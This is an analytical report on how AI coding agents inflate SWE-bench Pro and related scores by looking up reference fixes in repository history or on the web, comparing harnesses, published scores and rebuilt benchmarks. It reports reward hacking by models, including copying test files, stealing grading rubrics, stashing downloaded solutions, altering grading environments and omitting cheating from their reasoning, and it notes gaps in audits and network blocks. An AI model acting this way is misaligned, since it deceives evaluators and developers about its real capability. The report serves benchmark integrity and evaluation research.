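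Gui's result is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.8 can work on hard problems without searching for the answer, but it is only weak evidence that Claude models have stopped searching for answers. Luo and colleagues describe a run in which Fable 5, a later Claude model, had to write tests for a web application. It downloaded the project's own test file from GitHub and copied it word for word. Running Opus 4.8 on Gui's tasks with Cursor's prompts and effort setting would be a better way to find out why Gui's and Cursor's results differ.

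### A learned shortcut or greater resourcefulness

Gui and Jain also explain the behavior differently. Gui believes models learn the shortcut in training environments that leak the answers. Jain emphasizes ability, saying that smarter models are more resourceful and better at noticing that a solution already exists.

Some direct evidence suggests that training environments offer the opportunity. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents with several kinds of tasks, reports that models earned rewards by copying finished code from the environment. In one case, an agent took the required function from a folder of previously built files. The researchers then removed such copies, along with the leaked history.

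The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B was trained with leaked history. It estimates how often the model looked up fixes by counting commands such as one that lists the full history. The count is a rough measure because such commands also have legitimate uses, and the experiment does not show that Opus 4.8 learned to look up fixes this way.

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training methods have a large influence. But NIST cites an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. On Cybench, the only models CAISI caught using online solutions were o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable models it examined.

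Searches in Gui's sealed containers could reflect either reward hacking or resourcefulness. A model that had learned the shortcut would search out of habit, but a resourceful model might also search because it could not know in advance that the answer was missing. Both explanations also fit the finding that agents search more on difficult tasks. Training may make a model more likely to look for an answer, and its skill then determines whether it finds one.

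Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how its work will be graded, with apparently modest effects on its behavior. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Anthropic found the model speculating about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. This figure is not comparable with Jain's 63%, because an agent can copy a fix without mentioning a grader. AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning.

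A more direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one in containers that leak the fixes and one in containers that don't. If only the first copy later searched for answers in a sealed environment, Gui's explanation would have much stronger support. If both searched equally often, leaked answers in training would be an unlikely cause of the searching.

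## Other models, effort settings and published scores

Jain also ran both harnesses on SWE-bench Multilingual, with 18 combinations of model and effort setting. He gave SWE-bench Pro gaps for only three models, so the Multilingual results are better evidence on whether newer models lose more points and whether the effort setting matters. They also make it possible to test the claim in his title that reward hacking is "swamping" gains in model intelligence.

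### How the gap differs between models

These nine rows show the main contrasts. Jain calculated the gaps before rounding, so some differ slightly from the rounded scores.

| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Strict harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8 (xhigh) | 88.9% | 80.7% | 8.2 |
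| Opus 4.8 (high) | 83.1% | 79.3% | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.5% | 74.4% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

At max effort, the gap grew with each new version of Opus. But the benchmark has only 300 tasks, and by Wang's rule for paired comparisons, each gap has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points. Opus 4.8's 9.1-point gap is well outside that margin, while the difference between the gaps of 3.4 and 4.3 points could easily be chance. All 18 gaps are positive, which would be unlikely if the strict harness made no difference.

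Closing the channels also changes the ranking. Composer 2.5 is ninth of the 18 entries in the standard harness and last in the strict one. Opus 4.6 at max effort doesn't score any higher in the strict harness, but it moves up from fifteenth to eighth because most of the entries above it lose more points.

Composer 2.5 does not fit well with Jain's conclusion that reward hacking is far more common with newer, more sophisticated models. It has the lowest strict score in the table but the third-largest gap. The three open-weight models that Ludwig and colleagues tested on the same benchmark do not fit well either. None scored above 77% with the web blocked, yet blocking it lowered their scores by 9 to 13 points. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had higher strict scores than Composer 2.5 but much smaller gaps. Capability may matter, but a model's training and instructions probably matter too.

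Large gaps also appear outside Cursor's setup. Vaughan (2026) reports in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* that one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points on that revised benchmark, slightly more than Composer 2.5 lost in Cursor's study.

### Why a small gap does not mean few lookups

Jain published audit results only for Opus 4.8, so his comparison with older models relies on the score gaps, which do not measure how often a model looked up fixes.

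Other evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 often looked for shortcuts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the AI-risk nonprofit MIRI, cites findings by the evaluation group METR and by Anthropic. METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a task set called MirrorCode, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. On BrowseComp, Anthropic counted two successful and sixteen failed attempts by Opus 4.6 to recover the answer key.

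The growing gap could therefore have at least three causes. Newer Opus models may search more often, succeed more often when they search, or find fixes for more of the tasks they could not have solved alone. An audit of Opus 4.6 in Cursor's standard harness would help separate these causes by showing how many fixes the older model retrieved.

### More effort, more lookups

For Opus 4.8, the gap is between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the three lower effort settings and more than 8 at the two highest. The differences among the lower settings are within the margin of error, but the jump after "high" is less likely to be noise.

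Going from high to max effort raises Opus 4.8's score by 8.1 points in the standard harness but only 2.8 in the strict one, so closing the channels removes about two thirds of the gain. This is probably because an agent that works longer has more chances to get stuck and look for the existing fix. The pattern is weaker for Opus 4.7, where the gap between the two harnesses is 3.7 points at high effort, 5.1 at xhigh and 4.3 at max. For GPT-5.5, the gap rises from 1.1 points at medium to 3.4 at xhigh, but these differences are too small to establish a trend.

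Cursor measured the 14.1-point drop on SWE-bench Pro at max effort, two levels above Anthropic's default. Jain did not publish the drop at the default setting, but it would be well below 14 points if SWE-bench Pro follows the same pattern as Multilingual.

### Whether reward hacking is "swamping" progress

To test the title, one can compare how much Opus improved between versions in each harness:

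| Comparison | Gain, standard harness | Gain, strict harness | Share of the gain that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.8, max effort | 14.8 points | 6.0 points | 60% |
| Opus 4.6 to 4.8, high effort | 7.0 points | 4.0 points | 42% |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8, max effort | 6.4 points | 1.6 points | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8, high effort | 1.7 points | 1.5 points | 10% |

At max effort, "swamping" is a fair description, because the gain from Opus 4.6 to 4.8 is two and a half times as large in the standard scores as in the strict scores. At high effort, more than half of the gain remains in the strict scores.

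These shares are imprecise. The 60% comes from a difference of 8.9 points between the two gains. That difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true share could be anywhere from a fifth of the gain to nearly all of it. At high effort, the difference is only 2.9 points, so chance could explain it. The two comparisons between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are even less certain because the gains are small.

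The GPT results don't support the title. GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 in both harnesses at xhigh effort, so there was no gain that lookups could have inflated.

The strict harness also removed documentation, so reward hacking doesn't account for all of the 8.9 points. Some of the remaining 6.0 points may come from Opus 4.8 having memorized more fixes than Opus 4.6, rather than from greater skill.

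Even so, the strict scores show some real improvement at max effort. Opus 4.6 failed 23.9% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 failed 18.0%, a reduction of about a quarter. In the standard harness, the failure rate appears to fall by almost two thirds.

### Anthropic's published score

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reports a SWE-bench Pro score of 69.2%, 3.8 points below even Cursor's strict result. If Anthropic's tests had been as open as Cursor's standard harness, one would expect a score near 87%.

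Anthropic ran the model at max effort, as Cursor did, so the effort setting can't explain the difference. It used default sampling settings and averaged five trials. In the card's section on SWE-bench, Anthropic doesn't name the harness for SWE-bench Pro or state whether the agent had network access. It does name the harness for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and notes that agents in ProgramBench, where they rebuild existing programs, work without the internet.

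The card also describes SWE-bench Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage". The phrase may refer to the benchmark's copyleft licenses, but it is wrong as a description of the test itself, because the reference fixes for the public tasks are on GitHub.

Results from other versions of Opus give a better idea of what happened in Anthropic's runs:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic | Jain, standard harness | Jain, strict harness |
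|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Multilingual | 77.8% | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Opus 4.7, Multilingual | 80.5% | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Opus 4.8, Multilingual | 84.4% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 87.1% | 73.0% |

Anthropic's scores on Multilingual rose by 6.6 points from Opus 4.6 to 4.8, close to the 6.0-point gain in Jain's strict harness and far from the 14.8-point gain in the standard one. Comparing gains is safer than comparing individual scores, because a harness that helps or hurts both versions equally does not change the gain. Anthropic may have changed its setup between the two models, but the simplest explanation is that lookups added little to its scores.

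Gupta and colleagues' runs without internet access support the same conclusion. Opus 4.8 averaged 68.5% on SWE-bench Pro in those runs, within a point of Anthropic's figure.

Cursor's published score for Composer 2.5 on Multilingual is more clearly inflated, because it is less than a point above the model's score in the standard harness.

### Anthropic's check for memorized answers

On contamination, the Opus 4.8 card refers readers to the earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. That card describes a check for fixes that models remember from training.

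An AI auditor compares each patch with the reference fix and estimates the probability that the model had memorized that fix. The auditor counts matching code as evidence if other approaches were possible, and it also counts comments with the same distinctive wording. It ignores similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second, rule-based check looks for copied comments. If either check flags even one attempt by any model, Anthropic removes the task for every model and recalculates the scores.

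Anthropic chose a threshold of 0.7 to catch as many cases as possible, and the check removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark. Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 24.4 points on SWE-bench Pro before the check, and removing the tasks reduced its lead by at most 3.5 points on any of the three benchmarks. Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain Mythos Preview's improvement, though it acknowledges some signs of memorization in all three.

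Anthropic designed this check for training contamination, but it should also catch many fixes looked up during a run. The auditor judges the patch, and a patch copied from GitHub looks the same as one remembered from training. If Anthropic's models had copied fixes from the web in 57% of runs, as Opus 4.8 did in Cursor's standard harness, the check would probably have flagged far more than 15% of the tasks.

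This is indirect evidence that lookups were much rarer in Anthropic's runs, but it comes from other models, and the Opus 4.8 card gives no separate results for Opus 4.8.

Heiner, a speaker from the data company Surge, claimed that the Opus 4.8 card reports a SWE-bench score without disclosing contamination that his team had found, according to a talk summary by AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers. Surge compared how well models recalled benchmark material with how well they recalled other content from the same repositories. This is a sensible test because a coding model will have learned something about any popular project. But the summary gives no figures, so we can't tell how much the score might change. Anthropic also did not ignore the issue entirely, since the card refers to the Mythos Preview check.

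### Why the scores cannot be subtracted

The 17.9-point gap between Cursor's 87.1% and Anthropic's 69.2% is not a reliable measure of inflation, because the two companies used different harnesses (the software around the model), and that alone can change a score by more than 14 points. The same subtraction would imply that Cursor's strict harness still inflates the score by 3.8 points, or that Anthropic's harness is worse.

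CAIS ran three versions of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, both in Terminus-2, a harness that gives the agent only a command line, and in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. It blocked GitHub and hid the repository history in both sets of runs.

| Model (xhigh effort) | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
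| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Changing the harness added between 4.2 and 14.7 points. For the older GPT-5, the difference was about 25 points.

The harness can change which of two models scores higher. With the Terminus-2 harness, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and led GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points in the developers' published scores.

The Codex CLI runs also allow a rough check of OpenAI's published scores. CAIS's scores are 0.3 to 3.7 points lower than OpenAI's, and lookups may explain only part of the difference, because CAIS may also have used different prompts, time limits or hardware. The small size of the difference fits Jain's finding that GPT models have fairly small gaps. CAIS's comparison with Anthropic's scores stops at Opus 4.6, so it can't be used to check Opus 4.8.

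### How completely evaluators close the channels

CAIS published trajectories in which agents used the history or the web to find fixes. CAIS also warns that the official SWE-bench Pro images in Harbor, a widely available program for running agent benchmarks, may still have the same weaknesses. Someone who runs the benchmark by the normal procedure could therefore unknowingly give agents access to both the history and the web.

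CAIS's version also has weak points. It moves the original history to a hidden folder in the same container and restores it for scoring. An agent that searches the whole disk, as several did in Gui's experiment, might find it. The network block uses the container's hosts file, which maps domain names to addresses. It covers only GitHub, so copies of the code on other sites remain available. CAIS acknowledges that more powerful models may find ways around its protections.

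Poolside removed the leaked history, then had an AI judge examine every run for copied solutions, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*. After a further manual review, Poolside found no significant reward hacking. Laguna M.1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over four runs.

This kind of care can put a company at a disadvantage in its own comparison table. Poolside took most of its competitors' scores from their developers' announcements, including 50.9% for Qwen3.5 and 52.6% for DeepSeek-V4 Flash. If lookups added just 4 points to each score, Laguna M.1 would actually be ahead of both models, but the table doesn't show whether they did.

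### Comparison tables with mixed sources

Anthropic's comparison table for Opus 4.8 lists GPT-5.5 at 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro. Like most AI companies, Anthropic takes its competitors' figures from their developers or from public leaderboards, so Opus 4.8's apparent lead of 10.6 points may reflect different harnesses as well as different models.

*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) traces published scores through four product announcements from the same week and finds that companies had copied several of them from one another. Marie considers this acceptable if the source is clear and the test conditions match. He objects that a company may run its new model with the latest harness and the highest effort setting, then compare it with older or lower-effort results for its competitors.

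He also found that published scores for the same model can differ widely. On AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, Anthropic reported 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta reported 46.7%. The two companies may have used different tools, budgets or versions of the test, so the gap doesn't necessarily involve lookups.

Some tables make the problem worse by choosing the highest available score. For most benchmarks, Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) uses the maximum of the developer's own score and the scores on two kinds of leaderboard. It lists Opus 4.8 at 84.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 10 points above the 74.6% in Anthropic's system card. Choosing the maximum is generous to competitors, but it also favors the most permissive harness. If the same rule included Cursor's results, Opus 4.8's SWE-bench Pro score would be 87.1%.

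OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, so high scores on the benchmark deserve particular scrutiny. If agents could not pass any of those tasks honestly, the highest legitimate score would be about 70%. The actual limit is higher because an agent can sometimes guess what a faulty test expects. But an agent that scores 87.1% must have passed more than half of the broken tasks, and access to the reference fixes would make that much easier. The 80.3% that Poolside's table gives for Claude Fable 5 would also require passing about a third of the broken tasks.

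Readers can't tell from a published score alone whether the agent guessed, remembered or looked up its answers. Poolside released the full trajectory of every trial in its final evaluation of Laguna S 2.1, which scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, so outsiders can search those runs for copied fixes. Cursor released only short excerpts from its runs of Opus 4.8.

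## Benchmarks rebuilt to prevent lookups

To keep agents from copying the reference fix, evaluators can block access to it, check each run for copying, or choose tasks that have no public fix. Each method has drawbacks and none prevents all copying, so most rebuilt benchmarks combine several.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing later commits | History mining | Little, if older commits stay | Upstream lookup |
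| Blocking listed sites | Lookups on those sites | Finding every site with a copy of the fix | Lookups on other sites |
| Allowing only listed sites | Lookups everywhere else | Lost documentation and downloads | Fixes on the permitted sites |
| Grading in a fresh container | Credit for changes outside the patch | A second container for each run | Copying the fix into the patch |
| Auditing trajectories | Credit for lookups that the auditor finds | Reading every successful run | Lookups that the auditor misses |
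| Private or newly written tasks | Most lookups, if no public fix exists | Writing time and less outside checking | Accidental leaks |

Only the last remedy also protects against fixes that a model remembers from training.

### Closing the history and the network

An evaluator can remove later commits with a few extra commands when building the container images. This step alone would have stopped little of what Jain's auditor found in the standard harness, where web lookups were far more common than searches of the commit history.

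An evaluator can restrict network access with a blocklist of forbidden sites or an allowlist of permitted ones. If the blocklist is incomplete, agents can still copy fixes from the missing sites and score too high, whereas with an incomplete allowlist they may lack a library they need and score too low. Gaps in the allowlist are easier to notice, because a task that no agent can solve attracts attention, while a copied fix looks like any other pass.

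Blocklists and allowlists can both leave gaps. CAIS blocks only GitHub, and the package registries that Cursor permitted may have offered newer versions of the tested projects.

Cutting off the network completely can make some tasks unusable. Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they do not run reliably on its systems. Some are unreliable because their tests need a connection. Epoch AI calculates that the exclusion could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but it expects a much smaller effect because models had solved 11 of the 16 in earlier runs elsewhere.

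SWE-Bench Pro V2 avoids this problem by closing the network only while the agent works. Dan and colleagues open it during setup and again for grading, when the tests for 32 tasks download libraries. They also switch off the web search tools that some harnesses run outside the container, because blocking the container's connections would not stop them.

### Checking the patch and the trajectory

Some agents have also altered the environment that grades their work. Grading in a fresh container helps because only the agent's patch is carried over. This doesn't prevent lookups, since a copied fix would be part of the patch.

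A benchmark can allow web access if it audits trajectories. Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, gives agents internet access and has announced stricter leaderboard rules. Submitters must include the trajectory of every successful run. An AI judge reads these trajectories, and any run in which the agent found the solution online scores zero. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings, which matters because such judges sometimes mistake honest work for copying.

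The rules followed several incidents. In multiple runs, agents from the company ForgeCode had downloaded solutions and added them to an instruction file they wrote for themselves at the start. Terminal-Bench changed those runs' scores to zero. It also removed an agent from another company, OpenBlock, that had encrypted solutions in its program. Blocking web access would have stopped ForgeCode's downloads but not OpenBlock's use of built-in solutions.

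### How SWE-Bench Pro V2 was built

SWE-Bench Pro V2, published in October 2026, revises the public tasks that Cursor used. Most of its creators work at Scale AI, which also built the original benchmark. They removed the fixing commits from the repository histories, limited the agent's network access to the server that runs the model, and graded each patch in a fresh container. They also reviewed all 731 tasks for mistakes, which took far more work than the other changes.

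After an earlier round of repairs, they ran two audits:

- In the *artifact audit*, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference fix. A human auditor reviewed the results, and the audit flagged 161 tasks.
- In the *failure audit*, four combinations of model and harness attempted every task. An AI judge read the runs and decided whether the model or the task was to blame for each failure. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed.

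Twenty-three software engineers spent 404 hours checking the 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. When one of them changed an instruction, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new text without having seen the original task or the reference fix. The change went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Of the flagged tasks, 68 were repaired, 43 were left unchanged and 89 were removed.

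A final review of the whole set led to many more changes. Altogether, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and retired 89, which left 642:

| Main defect | Repaired | Retired |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or container | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
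| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 repaired or retired tasks make up 66% of the original set, but not all of them were necessarily unfair. For 223 of them, only the grading files changed, for example so that the grading program ran the relevant tests instead of all of a project's tests. Another 15 received new wording that did not correct a defect.

### How models performed on V2

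Opus 5, which Anthropic released two months after Opus 4.8, failed only four of the 642 tasks. Dan and colleagues also picked out 51 tasks as a Hard split, to separate models that score close together on the full set. These are eight of the 11 systems they tested:

| Model and effort setting | All 642 tasks | 51 Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (xhigh) | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (high) | 99.1% | 92.2% |
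| Kimi K3 (max) | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (xhigh) | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Inkling (xhigh) | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (high) | 87.2% | 52.9% |

A task could enter the Hard split if at least two of five model families had failed it, so low scores there are partly due to this selection. The split is also small, so Haiku 5.5's score of 52.9% has a margin of error of about ±14 points.

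The Hard tasks are harder for some models than for others. Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash on the full set but 29 points higher on the Hard split. The 50-minute time limit may have lowered Gemini's score, since 78 of its runs reached the limit and 13 of those failed, which is more than a third of its roughly 33 failures.

The harness mattered less than in CAIS's tests of GPT models. Dan and colleagues ran each of three open-weight models in three harnesses. The gap between the best and worst scores was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for Inkling.

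With the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5.0%) and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of them. This is far below the 57% of runs in which Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in Cursor's study. Opus 5 may be less inclined to search, but the two studies also used different effort settings and harnesses, and clearer instructions may have helped it get stuck less often.

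V2 can't show how much lookups would add to Opus 5's score. The model failed four tasks with the network closed, so a perfect score with the network open would be 0.6 points higher. A gap as large as Cursor's 14.1 points can appear only on a benchmark where the model fails enough tasks without lookups.

### Why scores can rise after lookups are blocked

Opus 5 scored 26 points higher on V2 than the 73.0% Opus 4.8 reached in Cursor's strict harness, although V2 restricts the network more tightly. The lowest V2 score, Haiku 5.5's 87.2%, is about the same as Opus 4.8's score with open web access. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of lookups, because both the tasks and the models changed.

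Correct work failed many of the original tasks. In an audit published in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task in its repository, and a researcher made the final judgment. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

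OpenAI found four main kinds of defect. Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions can all make a correct solution fail. The fourth kind, tests that check too little, lets an incomplete solution pass. Repairing a benchmark can therefore raise or lower scores, but most of the V2 changes that affect the agents' task help them.

One repaired task comes from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws. The agent had to make Vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. The original instructions told agents to keep each name exactly as the system returned it, so they reported "Sample.app". The hidden test expected "Sample", because the developers' fix removed the ending. Dan and colleagues had run four combinations of model and harness on the original version, and none solved the task. After they added the missing detail, all five systems they checked solved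 it.

An agent that looked up the reference fix would have seen that the ending had to be removed. V2 includes this requirement in the instructions, where every agent can read it.

Dan and colleagues report a similar pattern for 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Before the repair, there were 18 that no combination had solved, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those. This is the best evidence that the repairs themselves raised scores, because the earlier runs already used Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

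Changes to the grading program helped too. In a task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, every correct solution had to update a sample settings file. The hidden tests changed the same file, and the old grading program could not combine the two edits, so it marked correct solutions as failures. This kind of conflict spoiled 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 on the original benchmark and none on V2.

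Retiring tasks can explain only part of the increase. Opus 4.8 solved about 534 tasks in Cursor's strict harness. Even if it had failed all 89 tasks that V2 later dropped, it would have scored 83% on the other 642. Opus 5 scored 16 points higher than that, and the difference must come from the repairs, the newer model or differences in setup. Dan and colleagues did not run Opus 4.8 on V2, which would have helped to separate these causes.

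Some repairs may also have made tasks easier than necessary. Most of the 119 additions for missing requirements state an exact value, text, order or function signature that the tests check. The engineers were supposed to describe the required behavior without revealing how the developers had achieved it. The second engineer's check shows that the new instructions contain enough information, but can't rule out that they contain too much.

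The high scores may include memorized fixes as well, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge.

### The site-blocking approach of SWE-Bench Pro Verified

SWE-Bench Pro Verified, published a month before V2, makes fewer changes to the original benchmark than V2 does. According to Dan and colleagues, it blocks a list of code-hosting sites, hides test files and revises 102 tasks. Its creators chose those tasks from public bug reports and outside audits, including OpenAI's, and checked the revisions by having models attempt the revised tasks.

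Dan and colleagues consider their approach more thorough because they examined every task, had people test the new instructions and never changed a hidden test to match an instruction. They have an interest in emphasizing the limits of a rival revision. But the difference in network access is real, since a list of blocked code hosts can miss copies of a fix on other sites.

Blocking only code hosts still lets agents read documentation and technical discussions elsewhere, as programmers do. A score from SWE-Bench Pro Verified may therefore be a better guide to how an agent performs with ordinary web access, if the blocklist stops nearly all lookups. V2 gives stronger protection against lookups but measures how well agents work offline.

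On SWE-Bench Pro Verified, one model lost far more passes than it gained after the leaks were closed. The best systems solve almost all of V2, which seems to conflict with that result, but the V2 scores come from different models on repaired tasks and do not show how many passes any of them would have lost.

### Private and newly written tasks

Scale AI included private code in SWE-bench Pro from the start. Scale Labs' benchmark page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on those from startups' private codebases. GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. Scale Labs takes this as evidence that private code more realistically measures how well models handle unfamiliar projects. But the scores may be lower because the private tasks are harder, and both models date from 2025.

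Jain favors private code because agents tested on it can keep the tools they would have in real work. CursorBench takes its tasks from real sessions in Cursor's code editor. The tasks cover planning and code review as well as repairs.

Private tasks can still leak. Cursor notes that an earlier copy of its codebase accidentally ended up in the training data of Grok 4.5, a model from SpaceX, which now owns Cursor. Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% on CursorBench 3.2 at "high" effort, the same as Opus 5 at that setting. Cursor says the leak gave Grok an advantage but does not know how large it was.

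Outsiders can't examine the tasks to find out, or to explain other surprising results. On CursorBench 3.2, Opus 4.8 at max effort led Composer 2.5 by 6.2 points, 62.3% to 56.1%. In Jain's strict harness on SWE-bench Pro, the lead was 19.0 points. Composer 2.5 may be especially good at the work Cursor's customers do, or the tasks may favor it in ways that matter less to them.

Cursor also changes the benchmark over time. GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort scored 67.2% on version 3.2 but 40.9% on Cursor's leaderboard for version 4.1, which has new and longer tasks. Scores from different versions therefore can't show whether models have improved.

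FrontierCode, which the Geeky Gadgets article recommended, combines open-source projects with newly written tasks. It comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers, the developers in charge of open-source projects, wrote tasks for their own projects. The 150 tasks in the first version took over 40 hours each, or more than 6,000 hours in total. By comparison, the engineers' review for V2 took 404 hours.

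The projects are public, so an agent with web access might still find related code. But the maintainers often combined several pull requests or started from a request of their own, so those tasks have no single change to copy. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that in the October revision, the reference solution differs from the project's own pull request in 80% of tasks. An agent that copied the pull request might miss a requirement in those tasks, though copying it could be enough in the other 20%.

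Cognition also used another protection. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes the previous version, explains that agents could use the internet for legitimate purposes but scored zero if a review found that they had consulted a source containing the solution.

FrontierCode also judges whether a maintainer would accept the code, so its scores are much lower. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks of the first version and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Kimi K3, which solved 97.5% of V2, scored 17.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, and the best model, Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. These low scores mostly reflect stricter grading and harder tasks, so they aren't good evidence of how much models depend on lookups.

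Lu and colleagues published one task with an explanation of how models failed it. Agents had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. When a warning had several lines, Opus 4.8 used the new function only for the first line and printed the rest directly. The program's output was the same, but the solution failed because a maintainer required the function for the whole message. Other programmers can judge whether that rule is fair, but they can't check the rest of the first version because Lu and colleagues had no plans to release its tasks.

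Independent websites don't solve this problem if they only repeat a company's results. Epoch AI takes its FrontierCode 1.1 scores from Cognition's leaderboard and its CursorBench scores from Cursor's. It labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info". By contrast, Dan and colleagues released V2's tasks, its harness settings and the result of every run, so other groups can repeat the test. But AI companies can train on those tasks, which may make future scores harder to trust.
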